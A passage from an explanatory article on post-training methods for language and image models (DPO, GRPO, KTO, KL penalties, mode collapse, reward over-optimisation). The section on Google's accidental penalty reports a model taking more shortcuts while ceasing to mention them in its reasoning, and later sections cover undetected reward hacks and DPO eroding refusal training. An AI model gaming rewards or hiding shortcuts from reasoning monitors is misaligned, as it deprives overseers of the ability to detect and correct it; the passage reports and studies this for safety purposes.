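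However, DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The stored pairs also become less relevant as training changes the model's outputs. *DeepSeekMath* reports indirect evidence of this from fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. At first, answers from the starting model worked about as well as answers from the current model, but later the current model's answers gave clearly better results. If the pairs came from a different model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen answers before starting DPO, so that the reference model is closer to the source of the data.

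### Adapting the methods to images

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. The probability of the finished image is too hard to compute, so the policy gradient can't use it directly. Black and colleagues solved this by treating each denoising step as an action. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the current noisy image and predicts a slightly cleaner one. The software draws the next image from a bell-shaped distribution around that prediction, and the probability of this draw is easy to compute. The reward comes after the last step and applies to every step. One of their rewards favoured small file sizes, which users can't easily request in a prompt because captions in the training data rarely mention them.

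Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise completely determines the final image, so there are no step probabilities to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added noise to each step and corrected for it so that the overall distribution of images stayed the same. Too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the images and left nothing to reward. Training on images made in 10 steps, rather than the 40 used to make images for users, was more than four times as fast and didn't lower the final reward.

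GRPO still takes a lot of computation for images. The experiments in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) used 32 Nvidia H200 processors to train the FLUX.1-dev image generator. Each prompt required nine images of 15 denoising steps each, or 135 steps in total, before the model could learn from it.

With images, unlike text, the software can calculate how the score would change with every pixel and trace this back through the denoising steps to the weights, because pixel values vary continuously and the reward model is a neural network. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast this way as with the method of Black and colleagues. Tracing the score through all 50 steps uses a lot of memory and can produce very large, unstable gradients. Using only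 the last step gave the best results for the computing effort. *ImageReFL* (2025) describes a similar practice, which uses a single step chosen at random near the end of the process.

This method works only if the reward is differentiable, meaning that small changes in the image produce calculable changes in the score. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives physical simulations as an example of rewards that are not differentiable. A developer would first have to train a differentiable approximation of the simulator, even though the simulator's own scores are accurate. The method's speed also makes it easy to train the model too far. Clark and colleagues saw images improve at first and then become high-scoring near-copies of one another.

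Stored preference pairs work for images too. Diffusion-DPO, which the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) treats as the core method of this kind, applies the DPO loss along the whole denoising path. It adds noise to the chosen and rejected images and compares how well the new model and the reference model remove it. Training pushes the new model to do better than the reference on the chosen image and relatively worse on the rejected one. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) tested the method on the SDXL image generator. On one set of prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised the score from the ImageReward preference model from 0.51 to 0.76, compared with 0.58 for fine-tuning on examples. A separate aesthetic score didn't change.

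### What reward training added to one image model

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions, with an object detector checking the images. The model's accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of such prompts, rose from 63% to 95%. In a separate run that rewarded legible text, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Removing the KL penalty left GenEval accuracy at 95%, but an image quality score fell from the original model's 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the score was 4.01. In a third run, which rewarded predicted human preference, removing the penalty didn't lower image quality, but the model then produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise.

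The rise to 95% could mean that the model gained new abilities or only that it became more reliable. To find out which, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, used the models from before and after training to generate 32 images for each of 553 prompts that were not in the training set. They also applied a stricter rule than the benchmark's, requiring exactly the requested number of objects.

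For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original model could already produce a correct image for almost every prompt within 32 tries. After training, the model succeeded as often in one try as the original did in 4 to 10. Training helped more with spatial relations, raising the share of images with correctly placed objects from 16% to 94%. On 31 of the 100 spatial prompts, the original model failed all 32 tries, while the trained model solved those prompts 93% of the time. Even with 128 tries at each spatial prompt, the original model was less likely to succeed than the trained model was with one.

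This seems to conflict with the rule that a model learns nothing from a group without successes. The reward gave partial credit for drawing the right objects but none for an incorrect arrangement, so the model couldn't learn where to put them from a group of failures. Zhang and Liu suggest that successes on other prompts changed weights that all spatial prompts share. They didn't measure the gradients to confirm this, but their smaller training runs fit the explanation. At first, training only made existing successes more common. The model solved previously unsolved prompts later, and it took less time to do so when the objects had appeared in the training prompts.

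This affects whether training is worthwhile for a developer. Zhang and Liu estimate that generating eight images with the original model and letting the same detector pick the best would recover 90% of the improvement outside spatial relations, but only 41% within them. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* found only the first kind of improvement. Reinforcement learning made the most common answer correct more often, but didn't raise the chance that at least one of several answers was correct.

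The trained image model also produced less varied images. The average difference between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24 on the study's scale, and fell most for spatial relations. Some of this drop occurred because the model stopped producing wrong images, which had been wrong in many different ways. But the model also tended to use a single standard layout for the spatial relations it had learned to draw.

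### Choosing between the methods

Recent openly documented models use both GRPO and DPO. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a language model with GRPO, and DeepSeek used it again for its reasoning model R1. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team used DPO for most of its image generator's preference training, because training on stored pairs takes less computation at scale, and kept GRPO for small refinements. Reinforcement learning for the generator's 2026 successor was based on GRPO.

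For that successor, Xu and colleagues trained one model to create images and another to edit them, then trained a single model to imitate both. Its Elo rating for creating images, which is based on users' votes on anonymous pairs of images, rose from 1115 to 1193. By the standard Elo formula, users would prefer it to the version without this training about 61% of the time.

Training on all 40 denoising steps quickly led to reward hacking, in which the scores rise while the images get worse. The team therefore trained on a subset, mostly the early steps that determine an image's layout, whereas Clark and colleagues had used the last step. The team also trained a version without guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. That version's rewards rose steadily, but it gradually lost the ability to depict celebrities and imitate particular styles. The final version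 used guidance to generate images but not in the weight updates.

Fine-tuning on examples is the simplest alternative, but it can erase older behaviour. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analysed a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. They proved that fine-tuning only on examples of the new behaviour drives the probability of the old one to zero, and that if some of the examples show the old behaviour, the model keeps it with a probability equal to their share. Reinforcement learning can keep the old behaviour without such examples if its target distribution includes that behaviour.

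The table compares the main methods. Fresh samples come from the current model during training, and stored samples exist beforehand.

| Method | Data needed | Computing cost | Samples | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Good outputs | Low | Stored | Loses behaviour missing from the examples |
| PPO | Prompts and a reward | High: sampling plus a value model | Fresh | Exploits errors in the reward; the value model may be inaccurate |
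| GRPO | Prompts and a reward | High: many outputs per prompt | Fresh | Learns nothing from equal scores; exploits errors in the reward; loses variety |
| DPO | Pairs of chosen and rejected outputs | Moderate: a reference model but no sampling | Stored | Pairs become outdated; chosen outputs can become less likely |
| Differentiating through a reward model (images) | Prompts and a differentiable reward | Moderate: fast learning but heavy memory use | Fresh | Collapses into near-identical, high-scoring images |

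## What penalties do that rewards do not

Fine-tuning on examples only raises the probability of chosen outputs, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO also lower the probability of some outputs. Rewarding an output makes it more likely, but penalising one leaves open which others become more likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability taken from a penalised output moves to other outputs, some of which may be worse.

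### Where the lost probability goes

A model converts numbers called logits into probabilities, with each option's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Suppose users are tired of joke A, and the developer lowers its logit by 1. This multiplies A's share by e^−1, or 0.368, and reduces it from 0.50 to 0.184. The four shares now add up to 0.684, and dividing each by that total gives the second row of the table.

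| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| A's logit lowered by 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.219 | 0.073 |
| C's logit raised by 1 | 0.398 | 0.239 | 0.324 | 0.040 |
| One policy-gradient penalty on D | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

The bad joke is now almost 50% more common, although nobody rewarded it. Raising C's logit instead also makes A rarer, but it makes D rarer too.

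The last row shows the result when the model draws D once and receives an advantage of −1, with a step size of 1. The policy gradient lowers D's logit by 0.95 and raises each of the other logits by that output's own probability, so A's logit rises by 0.50, B's by 0.30 and C's by 0.15. D nearly disappears, as intended, but B and C also become rarer, and A gains all the probability that the other three lose. A penalty can therefore narrow a model's output even when it is applied to the right output.

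GRPO reduces the problem because the advantages within a group always add up to zero. Any group with a penalised answer also contains a better answer to the same prompt, and the same update makes that better answer more likely.

### Penalising words and single answers

Language models of the late 2010s often got stuck repeating a phrase when the software always picked the likeliest continuation. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty to ordinary next-token training:

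loss = −ln p(correct token) − α × Σ ln(1 − p(unwanted token))

The unwanted tokens were those already in the preceding text, apart from the correct next token, and α sets the weight of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.05, so the penalty shrinks as the token becomes less likely. Training the model to lower ln p instead would have no stopping point, because ln p has no lower limit. A second version penalised repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. The text became less repetitive, and human judges preferred it to text from the standard sampling methods of the time. The first term of the loss contributed to this result by shifting the probability taken from unwanted tokens to the correct next token at every position.

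A thumbs-down from a user comes with no such destination. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains directly on unpaired labels of this kind. Song classes it among the methods that use a separate score for each answer, as opposed to DPO's pairs. KTO borrows DPO's implied reward, r = ln(p_new/p_ref), and compares it with a baseline z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. Leaving aside a weight for each kind of label, the losses are:

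good answer: 1 − σ(β(r − z))
bad answer: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

If training lowers D's probability from 0.05 to 0.02, r is −0.92. With β at 0.1 and z at 0, D's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.477. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so an answer that training has already made very unlikely has little further influence. In the original tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO, and it still matched DPO after researchers removed up to 90% of the good examples. This makes KTO useful for products whose users complain more often than they praise.

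### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Every DPO training pair includes a preferred answer, but that answer can also lose probability because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Earlier researchers had noticed it and attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. To remove most of these complications, Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long.

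The preferred token still lost probability in every setting. Its largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was harmless because variants such as lower-case "yes" gained probability instead. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes", which means the opposite of both, rose sharply.

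This happens because of how a model computes logits. It represents the text so far as one list of numbers and every token as another, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the results. A DPO update on one pair moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. For example, if each list has two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis, "Yes" might be at (2, 0), "No" at (−2, 0) and "Never" at (−3, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1). Moving the text's list by that amount changes the logit of "Yes" by +2, of "No" by −2 and of "Never" by −4. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, so the loss falls, but the logit of "Yes" has risen relative to both. These numbers are invented and exaggerate the effect, but similar pairs are risky for the same reason, because subtraction cancels most of what the two answers share, including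 the meaning the developer wanted to keep.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers. They ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability when the two answers in each pair were more similar, and they gained probability in the least similar group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the losses.

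The same study shows that displacement can undo safety training. The researchers had two chat models each answer a set of unsafe prompts twice, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable to compliance. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals on more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs with DPO was meant only to teach refusal, but it cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set.

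Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores reversed the result, making refusals more common than before training. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the problem returned with larger shares. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The models were small by current standards, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, where displacement may be mostly harmless. A developer who wants to teach a firm rule should still use pairs in which one answer follows the rule and the other breaks it.

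### Training on wrong answers alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested training with penalties alone, which the results above suggest could make a model's performance collapse. Two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, generated answers to mathematics problems, and a program checked them. Some runs trained only on the correct answers, making them more likely, and others only on the wrong answers, making them less likely.

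The researchers measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training with penalties alone raised pass@k above the original model's level for every k up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training with rewards alone improved accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the success rate over many attempts, because the model's answers became less varied.

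This is odd, because in theory the two procedures have the same aim. Every answer is either correct or wrong, so raising the total probability of correct answers is the same as lowering that of wrong ones, and the updates are identical when averaged over all possible draws. But training uses a limited number of draws, and the updates from those can differ. If the joke model draws A and receives a reward, A becomes more likely and B and C less likely, although they are just as good. This continues after D has gone, so chance alone can gradually move the model towards a single joke. With penalties alone, drawing A changes nothing, and training stops once the model no longer draws D. GRPO's baseline has a similar effect, since a group of entirely correct answers produces no update.

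Penalties alone can work only if the probability they take from penalised outputs moves to good ones. Zhu and colleagues concluded from the gradients that it moves to other continuations already plausible under the model, so the training refines existing knowledge and adds little new. School mathematics suits this kind of training well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the base version of the open Olmo 3 model solved such problems 56% of the time on one attempt, but at least 94% of the time within 16. A model whose alternatives were mostly wrong would gain much less, because each penalty would tend to replace one wrong answer with another.

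### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

The discussion so far has assumed that the scorer recognises every bad output, but in practice it may see only part of what the model does. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes penalties in current use. A language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward accordingly, so a behaviour that the judge overlooks keeps its full reward. Some of these penalties apply in situations designed to provoke a particular behaviour, and others apply across several kinds of task.

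*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning the model writes before its answer, as well as to its other output. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without solving the task. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

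Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

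The joke example helps explain this result. The model was already producing outputs that took a shortcut and openly admitted it, and others that took the same shortcut without admitting it. The penalty fell more heavily on the first kind, so probability moved to the second, which was the most similar alternative. The model didn't need to plan to hide anything. A penalty acts on what the scorer detects, so it makes the behaviour itself rarer only if avoiding the behaviour is easier than avoiding detection. The same would hold for a filter that penalises rude words but misses polite insults.

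Google's stated policy is to avoid training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, or using the monitors' verdicts as a training signal. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this policy in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks such precautions have so far kept training from doing much damage to this kind of monitoring, though indirect pressure may still be making it harder.

An alternative is to teach the model to admit shortcuts before reinforcement learning begins. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had influenced its answer. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded following misleading hints. After this training, 6% of the model's responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% without the preparation and 99% with a different preparation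 meant to reduce the influence of hints. The successful method made shortcuts visible, and so much easier to fix, but did not necessarily make them rarer.

### When to use a penalty

A penalty is suitable when the output is clearly bad, the scorer can recognise it reliably, and its likely replacements are acceptable. Wrong answers from a model that is often right meet these conditions, and so does joke D. Joke A is a poor target because it has half the probability, and penalising it would move some of that to D. If the developer knows what should replace an unwanted output, it is safer to reward the replacement or fine-tune on examples of it, with or without a penalty. The developer can also remove unwanted material from the training data.

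After applying a penalty, a developer should first check what has replaced the penalised output by reading many answers to the same prompts from the model before and after training. With DPO, this means tracking the log-probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss. The developer also needs a check that wasn't used to apply the penalty. In Google's case, the solutions revealed what no longer appeared in the reasoning.

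Part of any fall in variety may come from the loss of wrong answers, as with the image model that Zhang and Liu studied. To separate this part from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average difference in meaning among all the answers, then among only the correct ones. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83.4% of the fall in variety remained among correct answers. On short programming problems the figure was 38%, so most of the variety lost there consisted of errors. Those models had been through several kinds of training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of penalties, but the same comparison works for a model before and after a single penalty.

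## Choosing how strongly to favour high-scoring outputs

Rewards and penalties determine which outputs gain or lose probability, but the size of the change depends on β, the weight on staying close to the reference model. For any β there is one best output distribution, given by the formula on which DPO is based. Perfect training would produce this distribution, which makes it possible to tell whether a loss of variety comes from the objective or from the training.

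### The best distribution for a given β

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

objective = Σ p × reward − β × Σ p × ln(p / p_ref)

Here p is an output's probability under the new model. Both sums are averages over the new model's outputs, so they combine into one:

objective = −β × Σ p × ln(p / (p_ref × e^(reward/β)))

Dividing each product p_ref × e^(reward/β) by the total of all the products, Z, gives the distribution from the DPO derivation:

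p_best = p_ref × e^(reward/β) / Z

The objective then becomes:

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p_best)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the model matches p_best. Each output's probability under p_best is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

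The table applies this to the four jokes, first with a reward of 1 for each good joke and then with a reward model that scores C slightly higher.

| Rewards for A, B, C, D | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.310 | 0.155 | 0.019 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| 1, 1, 1.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.414 | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.000 |
| 1, 1, 1.1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

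In the first two rows, A, B and C keep their original ratio of 10 to 6 to 3, because the three jokes have equal rewards and so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, whatever β is. Lowering β makes D less likely but doesn't make C more likely relative to A and B.

In the last row, where β = 0.01, the reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of C to A by e^10, or about 22,000, leaving A and B together with only about 0.02% of the probability. If the extra 0.1 was noise in the reward model, the model has gained nothing and almost stopped producing two good jokes.

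### When mode collapse is the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this formula that mode collapse often results from optimising the objective correctly. They want every high-reward output to have a high probability, but the usual settings rarely allow this. If rewards differ and β is small, the highest-scoring output gets nearly all the probability. They describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by about 10^43. When correct answers all earn the same reward, as when a program marks mathematics answers right or wrong, a correct answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to the common correct answers.

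At intermediate values, β determines whether a common output is more likely than a rare one with a higher reward. The two are equally likely when the gap in reward equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. If C's reward is 0.1 higher than A's, C becomes more likely than A once β falls below 0.1/ln(0.50/0.15), or about 0.083.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a small Qwen model to produce either a 1 or a 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the standard runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts that equal rewards would preserve the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the training process must have narrowed the model's outputs further.

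Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one explanation, based on the tendency of policy-gradient updates to favour outputs that are already common. When training simply maximises the average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs changes at this rate:

p₁ × advantage₁ − p₂ × advantage₂

At the start of training, A and B both have an advantage of 0.05, so the rate is 0.50 × 0.05 − 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.01. The ratio of A to B keeps growing as long as the model still produces some Ds. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back, but only weakly when β is small.

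The proposed remedy divides each reward by how often the output appears in the group, so that rare successes count for more. The model would then produce each of the three good jokes about a third of the time. In a test on a grid with several equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one destination, while the modified version reached them all. The method has to recognise when two outputs are the same, which is easy for squares on a grid but hard for essays.

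GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in a different way, which they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, the one most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, and every good output then receives this reward:

new reward = anchor's reward + β × ln(p_ref(anchor) / p_ref(output))

With β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1.051 and C gets 1.120. These bonuses cancel the differences in the probabilities the reference model gives the three jokes, so the best distribution gives each good joke a third of the probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their old rewards.

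With MARA, many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often, but the results on harder tasks were more modest. When a small Qwen model was trained on open-ended prompts, its score from a reward model not used in the training rose from 1.17 to 1.32 with GRPO and to 1.45 with MARA. The model gave an average of 4.14 distinct answers per prompt with MARA and 3.96 with GRPO, a difference well within the margin of error, and a measure of variety in meaning didn't improve. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 promising molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. MARA relies on the threshold being right, because a rare bad output that the reward model overrates gets the same bonus as a rare good one.

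### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use the same formula to argue that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, where the model collapses to a single output. If the reference model gives every output some probability, then so does the best distribution, because e^(reward/β) is always greater than zero.

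Both results are correct. Juneja and colleagues ask whether any output's probability reaches exactly zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all the good outputs remain likely. In the last row of the table, A still has a probability of about 0.00015, so a user would have to ask for nearly 7,000 jokes to expect to see it once. At β = 0.001 the probability would be around 10^−43, which is above zero but too small to affect any user or any training run that learns from samples. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

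### Why familiar answers score higher

Equally good jokes may not get equal rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the source of the coffee joke about getting mugged, Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether a base model gave a higher probability to the answer rated more helpful.

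It tended to be. They modelled the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln p_ref

and estimated α, the strength of the bias, at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42–47% higher odds of winning. Matching on correctness doesn't rule out other explanations, however. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more likely under a base model and more helpful, in which case some of α reflects real quality.

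Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best distribution gives:

p_best ∝ p_ref × e^((true quality + α × ln p_ref)/β) = p_ref^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The bias raises each old probability to a power greater than one, which favours outputs that were already common. The table shows the effect on the three good jokes with α = 0.57, leaving D out.

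| | Exponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, any β | 1 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| β = 1 | 1.57 | 0.625 | 0.280 | 0.094 |
| β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |

When rewards are biased, a small β is harmful even without noise in the reward model, because it strengthens the bias. With unbiased rewards, it did not change the ratios.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because the estimate of α is based on the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). For a joke of 20 tokens at β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.29, which gives A a share of 0.58 instead of 0.97. At β = 0.001 the exponent would be 29.5, and A's share would still be close to 1. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect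 than for its size.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Larger errors in the reward can make the outputs worse as well as less varied. In over-optimisation, the measured score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three outputs with initial probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model correctly ranks the first above the second, but gives the third the highest score because of a superficial feature. With a large β, training mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, and average acceptability rises from 0.743. As β shrinks, e^(reward/β) outweighs the third output's low initial probability, and the average falls towards 0.4.

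Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people. Its preferences supplied the training data for smaller reward models, and the researchers optimised language models against those while tracking the large model's score as the true one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed two formulas:

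choosing the best of n answers: d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The researchers chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but the reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

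Random error in the score doesn't necessarily make quality fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. The observed fall must therefore involve another kind of error, such as a few bad outputs receiving very high scores.

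Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that a reward model's errors matter most among high-scoring outputs, because the factor e^(reward/β) gives these so much weight that mistakes among the rest hardly count. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only the best 10% of outputs correctly came close to the ideal result after moderate training. One that reversed the order of the best outputs looked acceptable at first and then failed badly. They also trained a Qwen model using rubrics written by GPT-4.1. On health questions, adding criteria that distinguish between already excellent answers raised the Qwen model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. The added criteria delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it.

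*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how over-optimisation develops during training. A model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate medical test until about step 240, when its true score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 that score had fallen, while its score on the training rubrics had climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

DPO can also be overoptimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

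More data and larger reward models raise the peak true score, but data does so slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. This square root rises by only about 40% over the whole range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that when the reward models were themselves language models, larger ones led to better results, even when they were bigger than the model being trained. Reward models that reasoned before judging were more accurate on fixed tests but usually gave worse results when used in training.

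### Setting β and deciding when to stop

No value of β suits every project, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so the same β can act more strongly on some prompts than on others.

The developer can use the formula for the best distribution to choose a starting value for β. Suppose the reward model's scores for equally good jokes often differ by 0.1, and the developer doesn't want such a gap to change the ratio of two jokes' probabilities by more than a factor of two. Then e^(0.1/β) must be at most 2, so β must be at least 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.14. At that value, a gap of 1 still makes a bad joke about 1,000 times rarer relative to a good one. If the reward model's errors are nearly as large as the real differences in quality, no β will remove the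 bad jokes and keep the good ones, so the developer needs a better reward model.

A very small β can also erase older behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analysed a recent method that strongly favours the highest rewards and proved that it can lose an old behaviour entirely if the KL penalty is too weak.

Early stopping is the main alternative to a larger β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and a KL penalty only made it stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and later work suggests that the penalty has benefits early stopping lacks. Liu and colleagues' image generator, for instance, produced worse images without the penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output and used no reference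 model. Several of those runs over-optimised, while runs with a well-chosen KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate.

To stop at the right time, a developer can save versions of the model throughout training and have people, or a judge that played no part in the training, compare the versions' outputs. In the medical run, this would have favoured the version from around step 240. A fixed limit on the KL divergence is less reliable. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves the output distribution by at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, whereas reinforcement learning typically has to move the model much further for the same gain. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) notes that in image training, a KL penalty slows real improvement and early stopping may end it too soon.

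Developers can also collect new judgments on the model's latest outputs and use them to retrain the reward model, which then learns about the outputs it was scoring too highly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

### Other divergences, or none

The usual penalty, KL(new ‖ reference), is called reverse KL. Some researchers blame it for the loss of variety and recommend the opposite direction, forward KL, because it heavily penalises outputs the new model has dropped. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used forward KL and related measures to train models on mathematics and database queries. Accuracy improved on single and repeated attempts, and the models kept more of their older skills. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss of variety to reverse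 KL and proposes an approximation of forward KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the direction is the main cause. They derived the best distribution under a forward KL penalty:

p_best = β × p_ref / (Λ − reward)

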